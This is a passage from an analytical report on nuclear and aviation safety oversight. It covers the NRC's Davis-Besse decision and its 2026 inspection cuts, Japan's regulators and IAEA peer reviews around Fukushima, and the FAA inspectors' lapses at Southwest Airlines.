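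### A tenfold disagreement about risk

GAO asked three engineering professors to examine how NRC staff had estimated the risk. The staff had estimated core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents that damage a reactor's fuel per year of operation. They calculated that cracked nozzles would raise this frequency by 5.4 × 10⁻⁵, or about 1 in 18,500 per year. GAO found this increase too high under the NRC's guidelines.

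The NRC objected that GAO had taken an intermediate step for the result. The number assumed a full year without an inspection, but Davis-Besse would run for only about seven weeks past the deadline, or 0.13 of a year. Averaged over the year, the increase is

5.4 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.13 ≈ 7 × 10⁻⁶.

The NRC put it at about 5 × 10⁻⁶, which was within its guidelines. GAO replied that it had found nothing in the agency's records showing that the staff had used the smaller number this way when making the decision.

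The larger figure describes how dangerous the plant was while it ran with suspect nozzles, and the smaller one describes how much danger the decision added over the year. The NRC had a good argument for the smaller figure, since ignoring duration would make seven weeks of operation count as no safer than a whole year. But averaging over a year can make any hazard look acceptable if it is brief enough. A condition expected to damage a core once in 1,000 years of operation would come out at about 5 × 10⁻⁶ if the plant ran with it for only two days.

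The dispute arose partly because the staff had no guidance for deciding whether to shut a plant down. They instead used guidance for changes to an operating licence, where the altered risk normally lasts all year and the two figures are the same.

More importantly, neither figure included corrosion of the head. GAO's consultants considered this the main reason the estimate was too low, and added that a proper uncertainty analysis would have shown the estimate to be of questionable value. The NRC replied that leaks at six other plants of the same make had not caused corrosion because the heads there were clean, and that it had understood Davis-Besse's head had been cleaned too. The staff, their managers and the commissioners all relied on what FirstEnergy had told them about the head, so further review of the calculation could not have found the mistake.

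### Nobody had the authority to settle it

Each side was right about part of the case. The staff had judged the nozzles correctly. As the NRC pointed out, an inspection on December 31 would have found the same corrosion, so the delay did not cause the damage. It did leave the public exposed for about seven more weeks. The inspector general was right that the staff had not recorded their reasons, and GAO's work supports him on the demand for proof. GAO also found that the staff had first concluded that the plant did not meet several safety factors in the guidance, and that it was unclear how the plant later met them. GAO could not say whether the decision was reasonable, because the NRC had documented so little of how it was made. The charge about cost remains unresolved for the same reason.

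No one had the authority to rule between them. The inspector general could publish his findings. Disputes over his audits can go to the NRC chairman, but the chairman had written the rebuttal. GAO could only make recommendations, and the NRC refused two of the five. One was to write specific guidance on when to shut a plant down, which the NRC refused on the grounds that its existing rules covered the vast majority of situations and senior managers had to judge the rest case by case. The other was to find better ways to spot safety problems early, including a way to assess an operator's safety culture, meaning its commitment to putting safety first. The NRC considered such assessments subjective and thought they would draw its inspectors into running the plants.

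According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*, the plant's operator, FirstEnergy, paid the agency a fine of more than $5 million, the largest in its history, and another $28 million in a settlement with the Department of Justice. The task force had by then made 51 recommendations, many of them about the NRC's own work. The agency later trained its inspectors to detect corrosion and leaks, and it changed its reviews of safety culture to notice sooner when an operator was no longer putting safety first. GAO's advice on safety culture thus eventually had some success, although GAO had no power to enforce it.

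The operator's own workers found the cavity after the plant shut down for an inspection that the NRC had requested for another reason. None of the bodies that oversee the NRC helped to find it. The inspector general and GAO examined the agency's decisions only afterwards.

### An executive order and the power to dismiss commissioners

In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300 to reform the NRC. According to *The Inspector General's Assessment of the Most Serious Management and Performance Challenges* (NRC Office of the Inspector General, 2025), the order required the agency to propose revised regulations within nine months and issue final rules within 18. It also required fixed deadlines for licensing decisions, a smaller staff, and an advisory committee with only the people and functions the law requires. Some parts of the agency, including new reactor licensing, were allowed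 to grow. An earlier order had subjected the draft rules of independent agencies, including the NRC, to White House review.

Congress had already passed the bipartisan ADVANCE Act of 2024, which required the NRC to license reactors faster and find ways to make its inspections more efficient.

In June 2025, the president dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner, long before his term ended. The statute that created the NRC allows a president to remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The law on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, has the same wording. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three, a year after Hanson's dismissal, that these limits on removing FTC members are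 unconstitutional, and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had upheld them.

The argument for the ruling is that it lets voters hold one elected person responsible for what an agency does. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that such officials "exercise the president's power, not their own" and so must answer to him, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Supreme Court Gives Trump 'King-Like' Power to Purge Independent Agencies* (2026). In dissent, Justice Sotomayor argued that the Constitution's text and history, and long political practice, allow Congress to limit the president's reasons for dismissing them.

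The decision did not concern the NRC directly. According to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), Roberts accepted that some offices might not exercise executive power, and gave certain federal courts and the Federal Reserve as examples. The NRC seems unlikely to qualify, because it grants licences and fines operators. If it does not, it has lost its independence in appointment and removal. An official whom the president can dismiss for any reason would then have the final say in a dispute between the inspector general and the chairman.

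Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman since early 2026, denied before a House committee in April that the agency had lost its independence (Portuondo 2026, *'Not under attack'*). Democrats at the hearing cited staff cuts and new routes to a licence as threats to that independence. In June, Nieh argued that regulators must license reactors faster because demand for power is soaring (Acharya 2026, *'Independence does not mean isolation'*).

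### The case for fewer inspections

In February 2026, Michael King, the NRC's executive director for operations and most senior staff official, asked the commissioners to approve the largest change to routine inspections since the present system began in 2000 (King 2026, *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*). Together with other changes, including cuts that took effect in 2025 and cuts that the staff were proposing to security inspections, his proposals would reduce direct inspection of safety and security by 38%. A typical site with two reactors had about 2,012 hours of inspection a year, and a 38% cut would leave about 1,250.

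King mainly argues that plants have become safer while the amount of inspection has hardly changed. His figures for all American reactors include scrams (rapid shutdowns) and precursors (events or faults that bring a reactor closer to core damage). The NRC grades problems by colour, and green means very low safety significance.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Accident precursors per year | Down about 60% over 25 years |
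| Scrams per year | Since 2020, about half the level of 2000–2004 |
| Inspection findings worse than green | Since 2015, about 70% fewer a year than in 2000–2014 |
| Performance indicators worse than green | In 2015–2024, 86% fewer a year than in 2000–2014 |
| Routine inspection hours per site | Down about 7% since 2000 |

The staff kept at least two resident inspectors at each site and every subject in the original programme. They looked for savings in procedures that overlapped or rarely produced findings. For example, a team used to visit each plant every two years to check how well the operator identified and corrected its own problems. Over ten years, NRC inspectors recorded 972 findings under the procedure that includes this visit. Only 12 were worse than green, and the visiting teams found none of those.

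Operators must still correct every breach an inspector finds. The NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* calls resident inspectors the agency's "essential eyes and ears" and argues that the new system directs their time to areas with credible risks.

The commissioners approved most of this on March 25, 2026, but changed two parts. *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026) records that they kept the team visit the staff wanted to abolish, although it will take place every three years with two fewer people and a narrower scope. They also cut engineering inspections, which had averaged 280 hours a year, by more than the staff had proposed. The staff proposed a 175-hour inspection every year, but the commissioners decided to hold it every three years, an average of about 58 hours a year.

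NRC staff must review the new engineering inspections after 24 months and assess the combined effect of all the reforms, with December 2028 as the target date. They have authority to adjust the programme, which could include restoring inspections if safety performance declines significantly.

### What the safety record can miss

The strongest evidence in King's paper comes from measures that depend little on how hard inspectors look, such as sudden reactor shutdowns, which happen whether or not an inspector is on site. Inspection findings are less reliable. Their number reached a low in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted inspections, and rose again afterwards. King therefore gives less weight to green findings. He also notes that part of the fall in more serious findings came from changes to the thresholds for security, and that no formula can convert better performance into a correct number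 of inspection hours.

Scrams would not have revealed the cavity at Davis-Besse, though. According to the NRC's backgrounder, the corrosion caused no problems while the reactor was running. A hidden fault can count as a precursor only after someone has found it. The figures are therefore good evidence that plants have fewer breakdowns, but weaker evidence that they have fewer undetected faults. The NRC also risks repeating across the whole industry the reasoning it applied to FirstEnergy, whose good rating led to fewer inspections.

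One of the smaller changes is directly relevant to Davis-Besse. The staff recommended spending fewer hours on reviews of boric acid corrosion, based on a survey and the industry's record. This may well be sensible, because many plants have fitted new vessel heads made from alloys that resist cracking, and operators now have to examine vessel heads more thoroughly. But the experience of those plants is weak evidence about any plant that still has an older head.

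The reforms will also make future comparisons harder. The commissioners raised the threshold at which inspectors must document a problem, so the NRC will publish fewer findings of very low safety significance. King argues that the old test left too much to individual judgement, but small findings might also help outsiders notice when a plant's or an inspector's performance begins to slip. The staff had been due to evaluate the previous engineering inspections after January 1, 2027, at the end of their first four-year cycle, but the commissioners cancelled that review.

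The power to restore inspections depends on someone noticing a decline, and the commissioners did not define a significant decline. A numerical trigger, such as a given rise in precursors over two years, would be easier for outsiders to check and harder for a future commission to ignore.

### Fewer staff, narrower advice and unpublished dissent

The NRC has also lost many of the people who would notice such problems. GAO's *Nuclear Power*, published on September 28, 2026, found a net loss of about 500 staff between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement. The ADVANCE Act had given the NRC new powers to hire people directly, pay them more and award bonuses. By July 2026, the agency had paid 18 employees a total of $335,000 in performance bonuses and had not used the other two powers. A planning tool meant to identify critical shortages was repeatedly late. GAO recommended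 that the agency finish the tool and measure whether the new powers are working.

Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026), an opinion piece that favours the reforms, quotes GAO as reporting that most of the outsiders and officials it interviewed were not worried about the NRC's ability to ensure safety. It adds that the agency itself dismissed only four people, and that it recently approved construction of a new type of small reactor four months ahead of schedule. But the speed of licensing is little evidence of how well the NRC inspects, and the number of staff does not show who has left. According to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule*, Commissioner Bradley Crowell told a congressional hearing in May that the agency had lost its most senior and experienced people and would replace them with "interns and fellows". The White House's budget for 2027 proposes to cut nearly 200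 more posts.

On November 17, 2026, the NRC published a rule that limits the advisory committee to reviews required by statute and to safety issues that are "novel or noteworthy". The Vanguard USA reports that the NRC will no longer have to send the committee applications to renew licences, and that the committee will lose its regular review of the agency's safety research and its right to propose rules. The rule sets a minimum of seven members, compared with nine now. It takes effect on February 1, 2027, unless the NRC receives significant objections by December 17. Nieh argues that the rule focuses expert advice where it matters most, and the committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, has welcomed it. The commissioners can still ask for any review they want. But a committee that works mainly on request is less likely to raise problems the agency has not thought of, such as corrosion in a plant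 that everyone considers well run.

The inspector general continues to investigate, though he describes his resources as constrained. Between October 2025 and March 2026, his office published two audit reports on the NRC, one on its accounts and one on its main challenges. Neither made any recommendations. The office also completed 11 investigations of the agency. One examined the NRC's decision to let some plants test certain valves every six years instead of every two. These valves keep high-pressure reactor water out of pipes that could not withstand it. The inspector general found no immediate safety problem and did not confirm an allegation that the NRC had abandoned its risk goal, but he found that the agency had not adequately explained why it was departing from a technical position it had held for decades. Meserve had promised in 2003 to prevent similar documentation failures.

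In another case, someone at the NRC apparently gave outsiders information about a draft rule on radiation exposure, in breach of agency policy. The inspector general investigated but could not identify the person. An agency has good reasons to protect drafts, but the office that investigates leaks is also the one employees are supposed to trust with their complaints, which may discourage some of them from speaking to anyone.

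Official dissent can also remain out of public view. While King's staff were preparing the inspection changes, someone filed a non-concurrence about the new threshold for documenting problems. King's paper acknowledges it and refers the commissioners to an enclosure containing the non-concurrence and management's response. The NRC published the rest of the paper but withheld that enclosure. The commissioners therefore knew of the objection when they voted, but outsiders cannot judge whether management answered it well.

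On September 18, 2026, Representative Marcy Kaptur and Senator Patty Murray asked to see that objection and all other non-concurrences and differing professional opinions about changes made under Executive Order 14300, with management's responses and the commissioners' votes. In their letter, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), they supported efficient regulation but doubted that the NRC had studied the combined effect of the changes, which they counted as 27 rulemakings affecting 47 regulations. They also asked what level of performance would lead the agency to restore a requirement it had dropped.

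The letter gave the NRC 15 days, until October 3, and no reply appears to be public. In August, the NRC (2026) had refused Murray's request for more time to comment on its proposed radiation rules because it considered 45 days enough. Kaptur and Murray are the most senior members of the minority party on their subcommittees. They can ask for the documents and publicise a refusal, but they need the majority's support to subpoena the documents.

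## Japan before and after Fukushima, and peer review by the IAEA

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant off from the power grid, and a tsunami then flooded most of its emergency generators. Without power for cooling, three reactors melted down. Two public bodies were responsible for judging whether Japan's nuclear plants were safe, and one was supposed to check the other. In 2007, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation, had sent a team of foreign regulators to review this arrangement.

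### Two reviews and one set of guides

The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) licensed Japan's nuclear plants. It belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. The Nuclear Safety Commission was outside the ministry. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007) describes a procedure called the double check, in which NISA reviewed a licence application and the commission then reviewed NISA's work. The commission could demand reports from NISA. It could also send recommendations to the minister in the prime minister's name, and the law required the minister to consider them.

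The commission also wrote the safety guides that NISA used as its criteria for issuing licences, so when the commission double-checked a licence, it was assessing whether NISA had applied those guides correctly. A second review of this kind can catch a missing document or a wrong calculation, but not a mistake in the guides, because both reviews rely on them.

One guide did contain such a mistake. In 1990, the commission told designers that they need not plan for a long loss of all alternating-current power, because workers could be expected to repair the grid or the emergency generators. At Fukushima, workers could not repair them in time. This is a case of correlated error. Also, because the double check applied to licensing, neither body had occasion to reconsider the assumption at plants that were already licensed.

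Japan's parliament appointed an independent commission under the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa, which reported in July 2012. It called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, the company that ran the plant. It found that NISA and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami that reached the level of the plant's site could cut off all its electricity, yet NISA had not made TEPCO act. The operators knew much more about their plants than the regulators did, and they lobbied to delay or weaken new rules. Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident* quotes the commission's criticism of "ignorance and arrogance" in the organisations involved.

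In his preface to the English edition, Kurokawa also blamed Japanese culture, including a reluctance to question authority. The political scientist Gerald Curtis objected in the Financial Times that blaming culture leaves nobody responsible. In his view, particular people had made bad choices, and others in their place might have made better ones. Inspectors at Davis-Besse in the United States overlooked a corroding reactor in a very different culture, which supports his argument to some extent.

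The case for regulatory capture is stronger in Japan than at Davis-Besse, because the inquiry documented what the industry wanted and how it pressed for it. But capture cannot explain the whole failure, because even members of the Nuclear Safety Commission who were fully independent of the industry would still have double-checked each plant against the commission's own guides.

### How an IAEA review works

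The IAEA introduced its Integrated Regulatory Review Service in 2006 and counts 149 missions through the end of 2024. Each mission is a peer review by regulators from several countries. The IAEA describes the service as a way for regulators to learn from one another and says it is "neither an inspection nor an audit".

The government formally requests a review, usually two or three years ahead, and agrees the scope with the IAEA. It can ask to leave out certain agencies or facilities if it gives a reason.

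The regulator then assesses itself, which usually takes more than nine months. It answers sets of questions based on the IAEA's safety standards, attaches evidence, identifies its weaknesses and drafts a plan to correct them. Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority, which replaced NISA and the commission in 2012, says it began preparing for its latest review in January 2025. Each division drafted answers, and colleagues who knew the IAEA's standards reviewed the drafts. The authority's commissioners debated the material in October and sent it to the IAEA on November 25, two months before the team arrived.

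The IAEA picks the team in consultation with the host country, to avoid conflicts of interest. The team typically has 12 to 21 international experts, led by a senior regulator. They spend 9 to 15 days reading documents, interviewing staff and watching inspections. This lets them check some of the regulator's self-assessment, but most of what they know before they arrive comes from it.

The team compares what it finds with the IAEA's standards. It makes a recommendation when a country falls short of a Safety Requirement, which the IAEA says must be met. It makes a suggestion when a change is not essential for meeting the requirements but would bring the country closer to the good practice described in a Safety Guide. It can also commend practices for other countries to copy. The host country checks the draft report for factual errors. The IAEA encourages the country to publish the final report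 but cannot force it to.

After two to four years, a follow-up mission checks what the country has done about the advice. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service Guidelines* (2018) recommend a new full review every ten years. At no stage can the IAEA impose sanctions, such as fining a government, suspending a regulator or closing a plant. Each state remains responsible for safety on its territory.

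Countries with nuclear plants also review one another under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a treaty in force since 1996. Every three years, each party writes a report on how it meets its obligations. The other parties read it, send written questions and discuss the answers at a meeting in Vienna. Unlike the IAEA missions, these reviews are compulsory for members, but they rely on governments' own reports and carry no penalty. The convention requires an effective separation between regulating nuclear power and promoting it. Japan was a party throughout the years when NISA was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

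### What the reviewers told Japan in 2007

The 2007 team of ten regulators from nine countries and a few IAEA staff spent six days in Japan. André-Claude Lacoste, the head of the French regulator, led it. At NISA's request, the team looked only at the safety of nuclear power plants and left out radiation protection.

The team reported that Japan had a comprehensive legal framework for nuclear safety and praised it for improving the framework after incidents. It also found that the responsibilities of the various bodies seemed "intertwined". Its first recommendation was to clarify the roles of NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission, especially in producing safety guides. The reviewers came close to identifying the main weakness of the double check, which was that both bodies could make the same mistake, but they treated the problem as one of unclear roles.

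The review team was more lenient about NISA's place in the ministry. The IAEA's standards required a regulator to be "effectively independent" of organisations that promote nuclear technology, and the team concluded that NISA was effectively independent of the ministry's energy agency, to which it was attached. The team noted that the law required the minister to put safety first if it conflicted with promotion, and only suggested that legislation could reflect NISA's independence more clearly. But the minister was still responsible for both safety and promotion, and he decided whether they were in conflict. The team also listed NISA's programme for managing its relationships as a good practice, and urged NISA to keep up frank but formal relations with the industry.

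During their stay, the reviewers visited the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant. On July 16, about two weeks after they left, an earthquake shook the plant harder than its designers had allowed for. The reviewers had examined how NISA organised its work, and that kind of review does not check whether the earthquake estimates used to license a plant are right.

Japan left both bodies in place and had not asked for a follow-up mission by the time of the Fukushima accident. In 2016, Masakazu Shima, a Japanese regulator, said Japan had never acted on the 2007 mission's concerns about inspections (Claims Journal, 2016). Nobody outside Japan could make it act, and the accident exposed problems that three layers of review had not corrected.

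### The new regulator

Parliament abolished NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission in 2012 and gave their work to the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), a commission outside the ministry that promotes nuclear power. A "no-return rule" was meant to stop NRA staff from going back to jobs promoting nuclear power. The parliamentary inquiry had called for a permanent parliamentary committee to supervise the regulator, and the lower house set up a special committee on nuclear issues in 2013. According to Ibaraki Prefecture's *ワーキングチーム検証結果*, the findings of a working team on nuclear safety, the NRA also has two committees of outside experts to check how well its regulation works. The NRA set up these committees itself, so they are not fully independent of it.

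In January 2016, an IAEA team reviewed the NRA for 12 days. The IAEA (2016) reported that the NRA had shown independence and transparency since its creation but needed more technical competence as reactors prepared to restart. Philippe Jamet, the French regulator who led the team, told reporters that the inspection rules were complex and rigid and did not give inspectors enough freedom to react at once. He thought inspectors should be able to go anywhere in any plant at any time. Jamet knew the system, having given the IAEA's closing remarks at the 2007 mission.

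This time Japan's parliament acted, amending the law in 2017. A new inspection system that gives inspectors free access to plants took full effect in April 2020. After a follow-up visit in January 2020, the IAEA said that Japan had strengthened its inspections and made significant progress, and recommended further work on transport safety and on protecting workers from radiation.

The next full review ran from January 26 to February 6, 2026, with 18 experts from 17 countries and five IAEA staff. By the NRA's account, the team found that the regulator had clear leadership and focused on safety and on effective and efficient regulation. The final report reached Japan on May 6, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *2026 IRRS mission report to Japan from IAEA* (2026). Japan's ambassador had already cited the mission on March 2, telling the IAEA's board that it had confirmed a stronger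 regulatory framework and the regulator's independence (Kaifu, 2026, *Statement by Ambassador KAIFU Atsushi at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting*).

### A fraud that the reviews did not find

The 2026 mission opened on the same day that NRA officials entered the headquarters of Chubu Electric Power to investigate fraud, as The Star reported in *Japan’s nuclear watchdog starts probe of plant operator’s HQ over data fraud* (2026). The company wanted to restart two reactors at Hamaoka, a plant above a tectonic plate boundary. To do so, it had to estimate the strongest shaking an earthquake might cause there.

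Chubu told the NRA that it had collected 20 sets of seismic wave data at random and used data close to their average. In fact, according to Nuclear Engineering International, it had asked a contractor to choose favourable data from more than 1,000 sets, and in some cases from nearly 30,000. A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a company would like to use a wave from the mildest 1%. The chance that 20 random waves include at least one that mild is

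1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%,

and such a wave would be far from the average of the 20. Among 1,000 waves there would be about ten to choose from. A regulator who sees only the chosen data cannot tell how many the company discarded.

The NRA broadly approved Chubu's estimate in 2023. It learned of the fraud in February 2025, when a whistleblower used the reporting system provided by the reactor law. It spent months checking the facts with Chubu before the company admitted the misconduct in December, and the public learned of it in January 2026. The NRA normally publishes its dealings with power companies, but according to *Chubu Electric's Data Cherry-Picking Discovered via Whistleblowing*, it kept this case quiet to protect the whistleblower and the investigation. Chassang and Padró i Miquel recommend this sort of secrecy when an informant might face retaliation. Newsday reported that the NRA suspended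 its review of the reactors after confirming the falsification.

The IAEA's teams do not recheck individual licence applications, and the 2023 approval came after their 2020 visit, so it would be unfair to blame them for missing the fraud. But the case limits how much can be inferred from their praise. The NRA was independent of the ministry and free to act against Chubu, but it relied on the company for information. If NRA staff had drawn the 20 waves themselves, Chubu would have had nothing to select. An IAEA team could usefully ask a regulator how often it selects from an operator's raw data itself.

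Some critics in Japan think the NRA has become too lenient as well. In a presentation for the campaign group FoE Japan, *劣化する原子力規制* ("Deteriorating nuclear regulation"), Mitsuta (2026) argues that the NRA meets repeatedly with an industry association but not with critical experts or citizens' groups. She also says it extended the life of an old reactor at Takahama without checking the original data on metal samples that show how the reactor vessel is ageing. That example came from citizens who are suing over such reactors, so it reflects one side of a legal dispute. Mitsuta also objects that Japan's reactor regulation law no longer contains the rule that limited operation to 40 years in principle. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, frequent meetings and looser rules are reasons to investigate capture, but they do not prove it. The NRA's treatment of Chubu is evidence that it can act against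 a power company.

Peer reviewers' advice can also support changes that critics such as Mitsuta would dislike. In 2026, Japan's prime minister received recommendations to simplify regulation, including by lengthening the intervals between periodic inspections where risk assessments allow. According to JAIF, a nuclear industry association, the recommendations adopted a "graded approach", which matches scrutiny to risk and which an IAEA mission had also raised. The principle is sensible, but it works only if the regulator knows where the risks are, and at Hamaoka the company had distorted the information the regulator needed to judge them.

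### Who reviews the IAEA?

The IAEA uses radioactive materials in its own laboratories in Vienna, Seibersdorf and Monaco, and a regulator on its staff oversees their safety. In autumn 2024, a review team examined this regulator for the first time, at the request of the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi. World Nuclear News' *IAEA is subject of an IRRS review mission for first time* (2024) lists ten senior regulators on the team, including experts from Britain, Canada and the United States, as well as two IAEA staff members.

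The IAEA organises reviews of national regulators, and national regulators in turn review the IAEA's own regulator, forming a circle somewhat like the one Hurwicz imagined. The IAEA reported that these reviewers found a well-established system but advised it to consider formal arrangements to keep its regulator independent, and to check whether the regulator had enough money and staff. The advice is apt because the regulator, like NISA, works inside an organisation that promotes the technology. The IAEA's statute gives it the aim of expanding the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity.

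The reviewers examined how the IAEA controls radiation in its laboratories and in its activities in member countries. However, they did not examine how well its peer reviews find faults in national regulators, which people who rely on those reviews would want to know. The IAEA also ran the review, supplied two members of the team and wrote the standards the reviewers applied. This is normal for the service, but here the IAEA was also the organisation under review.

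Reviewers do sometimes criticise a regulator's independence, even though members of this small profession might be expected to go easy on one another because a reviewer may later host a review. World Nuclear News reports in *Nigerian regulator committed to safety, says IAEA* that a mission to Nigeria praised the regulator's commitment but found challenges to its independence in carrying out its decisions. The team recommended that the government make the regulator effectively independent and separate it from bodies whose interests could influence its decisions.

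That is a much firmer response than Japan received in 2007 under a very similar standard. The Nigerian regulator may simply have had less freedom in practice than NISA. Reviewers may also find it easier to criticise a country with one small research reactor than a major nuclear power. Two missions are too few to decide between these explanations, but the Nigerian case shows that peer reviewers do not always avoid the subject.

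### Does peer review improve regulators?

Most of the evidence on IAEA peer review comes from the reviewers. In 2019, an IAEA mission to the United Kingdom made 24 recommendations. According to the UK government's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow up mission 2024* (2024), the follow-up team closed 19 of them and made four new ones, three of which concerned the resources of bodies that regulate radiological safety. This suggests that Britain took the advice seriously. But the follow-up team belonged to the same service that gave the advice, and a country can carry out a recommendation without making its plants any safer.

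Comparing countries by the number of recommendations they receive would not help either. The IAEA warns against this in the 2007 report because the number does not measure how good a regulator is. A regulator that assesses itself frankly and shows the review team more could receive more recommendations than one that hides its problems.

Japan changed its inspection law after the 2016 mission, in the direction the team had advised. This is good evidence, independent of the reviewers' judgement, that a review can help produce reform, although the Fukushima accident had already made reform much easier. The 2007 mission gave similar advice about inspections to a government under less pressure, and nothing happened. Peer review may therefore work mainly by giving arguments to people who already want change.

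The accident also provided an unplanned test of the 2007 review, because it revealed defects that could be compared with the team's findings. The team had correctly identified the confused roles of the two bodies, but it had accepted NISA's position inside the ministry. Japan later considered that position so serious a defect that it abolished the agency. One test is weak evidence about the other missions, and the IAEA has changed its standards and methods since then.

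Governments volunteer for review, and those that do may already intend to improve, so their regulators might have become better anyway. A fair test would have to account for this. Because governments request reviews two or three years in advance, researchers could compare regulators that have just had a review with others still waiting for one they have requested. Outside engineers could repeat a random sample of each regulator's licence reviews from the operators' raw data and count the errors its staff missed.

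## The Federal Aviation Administration's inspectors at Southwest Airlines

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), part of the US Department of Transportation (DOT), regulates American airlines and has an inspection office for each large one. In 2007, a supervisor in the Southwest Airlines office let the company fly planes that had missed mandatory checks for cracks. Two inspectors reported him, and their complaint eventually reached Congress. The FAA later gained an internal office to hear such complaints, which was tested by a second scandal at Southwest.

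### How many aircraft

In 1988, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost a large part of its fuselage at 24,000 feet, and one person died. The FAA responded with an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect aircraft for a known danger. By 2007, older 737s that had made 35,000 flights needed a fuselage inspection every 4,500 flights. An airline that misses such an inspection must ground the plane at once, and an FAA inspector who learns of the lapse must make sure the airline does so.

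The fullest account is *Actions Needed To Strengthen FAA's Safety Oversight and Use of Partnership Programs* (Scovel, 2008), the DOT inspector general's testimony to a House committee. Southwest discovered on March 14, 2007 that it had missed inspections, and the next day it told Douglas Gawadzinski, the FAA's principal maintenance inspector for the airline. He encouraged Southwest to use a voluntary disclosure programme that spares airlines a penalty for violations they report themselves, but he did not ground the planes.

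On March 19, Southwest falsely reported in writing that it had stopped flying the uninspected planes. Gawadzinski knew they were still flying because he had permitted the flights. The planes carried about 145,000 people on 1,451 flights in the nine days after Southwest first told him about them. Inspections found cracks in five of the planes. Southwest said on March 23 that it had finished the inspections, but Scovel's list of aircraft dates one of those five inspections to April 27.

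Accounts of the affair give different numbers of aircraft because Southwest revised its count and later reported further lapses.

| Date of report | Aircraft | What they had missed |
|---|---|---|
| March 15, 2007 | 100 | Fuselage inspection (first estimate) |
| March 19, 2007 | 47 | Fuselage inspection (formal report) |
| Later correction | 46 | Fuselage inspection (final count for the 2007 lapse) |
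| March 20, 2007 | 70 | Inspection of the standby rudder system |
| February 22, 2008 | 3 | Fuselage inspection, missed again |
| March 12, 2008 | 38 | Inspection of windows and upper fuselage |
| March 20, 2008 | 1 | Fuselage inspection |

The 46 planes carried about 6 million passengers on 61,224 flights while overdue, and some were overdue for nine months. FAA reviewers put the number of planes at 47 throughout 2007. The local office could have checked that number by asking for the planes' tail numbers, but did not obtain them until November. Southwest found the last plane in the table only because Scovel's staff asked it to verify its figures.

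### How the complaint got out

On March 22, 2007, one of the two inspectors saw a mechanic at Chicago's Midway Airport repairing a crack in a plane. The inspector believed the plane was on Southwest's list, and it had flown the day before. A colleague told him Gawadzinski had allowed the flights. The two inspectors, Bobby Boutris and Douglas Peters, helped their office manager, Michael Mills, work out what had happened.

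Mills had been trying to restrain Gawadzinski since 2005. He says in *Congressional Testimony* that he went to regional managers that year with about two dozen letters in which Gawadzinski had only expressed concern about matters that Mills thought called for enforcement. By his account, the managers treated the dispute as a personality clash, sent both men to mediation and told Mills to stop documenting his subordinate's conduct. Mills was defending his own reputation, but Scovel's findings support him on the main point. A reviewer from another FAA office concluded in December 2005 that five such letters should have been enforcement actions, and Scovel found no evidence that the FAA acted on that conclusion.

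After Mills reported the missed inspections, the regional office sent a team of inspectors from another office. On April 16, 2007, the team concluded that Southwest had knowingly flown unairworthy planes and that Gawadzinski had condoned it. On May 8, the region removed Gawadzinski and Mills from their office. It then commissioned further reviews, and in one, Gawadzinski admitted he had been wrong and explained that grounding the planes would politically "have negative consequences for the FAA". The FAA opened a case against Southwest on November 16, seven months after the team had established the main facts.

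Boutris lost his oversight duties for five months while the FAA investigated an anonymous complaint against him. Gawadzinski had brought the complaint to Mills and attributed it to someone at Southwest. Nobody substantiated it. Scovel also reported that someone had repeatedly disturbed one whistleblower's desk and, in February 2008, delivered an implied death threat to his home.

Mills testified that the two inspectors sought whistleblower protection. The Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency, provides this protection to federal employees and also receives their disclosures of wrongdoing. If it finds a disclosure credible, it refers the matter to the head of the department concerned, who must investigate and report back. The special counsel then decides whether the findings appear reasonable and sends them to the president and Congress. Unlike the NRC's dissent channels, which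 leave the decision with the managers a complaint concerns, this route takes the complaint past those managers, although the department still investigates itself.

On February 6, 2008, the chairman of the House transportation committee asked the inspector general to examine how the FAA had handled the complaints (DOT Office of Inspector General, *Audit Initiated of FAA's Oversight of Airlines' Regulatory Partnership Programs*, 2008). In March, after the affair became public, the FAA proposed to fine Southwest more than $10 million and ordered its inspectors at other airlines to check a sample of directives. The committee held its hearing on April 3.

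By then the FAA had known the essential facts for almost a year. Going outside the agency helped more by reaching people who could make the FAA act than by detecting the violation.

### Why one inspector had so much power

Scovel accepted that voluntary disclosure has a good rationale, because airlines that are not fined for reporting problems will disclose some that inspectors would never find. Under the FAA's programme, an airline avoided a fine only if it stopped the violation immediately, reported it before the FAA learned of it some other way, and corrected the underlying cause. But a single principal inspector could accept a report and close it without any manager seeing it. Gawadzinski closed the March 2007 report within weeks, after Southwest promised to counsel its staff and hire one more person. Between December 2006 and March 2008, the airline disclosed eight violations of four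 directives, and the FAA accepted five of these disclosures into the programme.

Gawadzinski judged disclosures from a Southwest programme run by a former FAA inspector who had reported directly to him. The former inspector had joined the airline in September 2006, two weeks after leaving the FAA, and also managed its compliance with directives.

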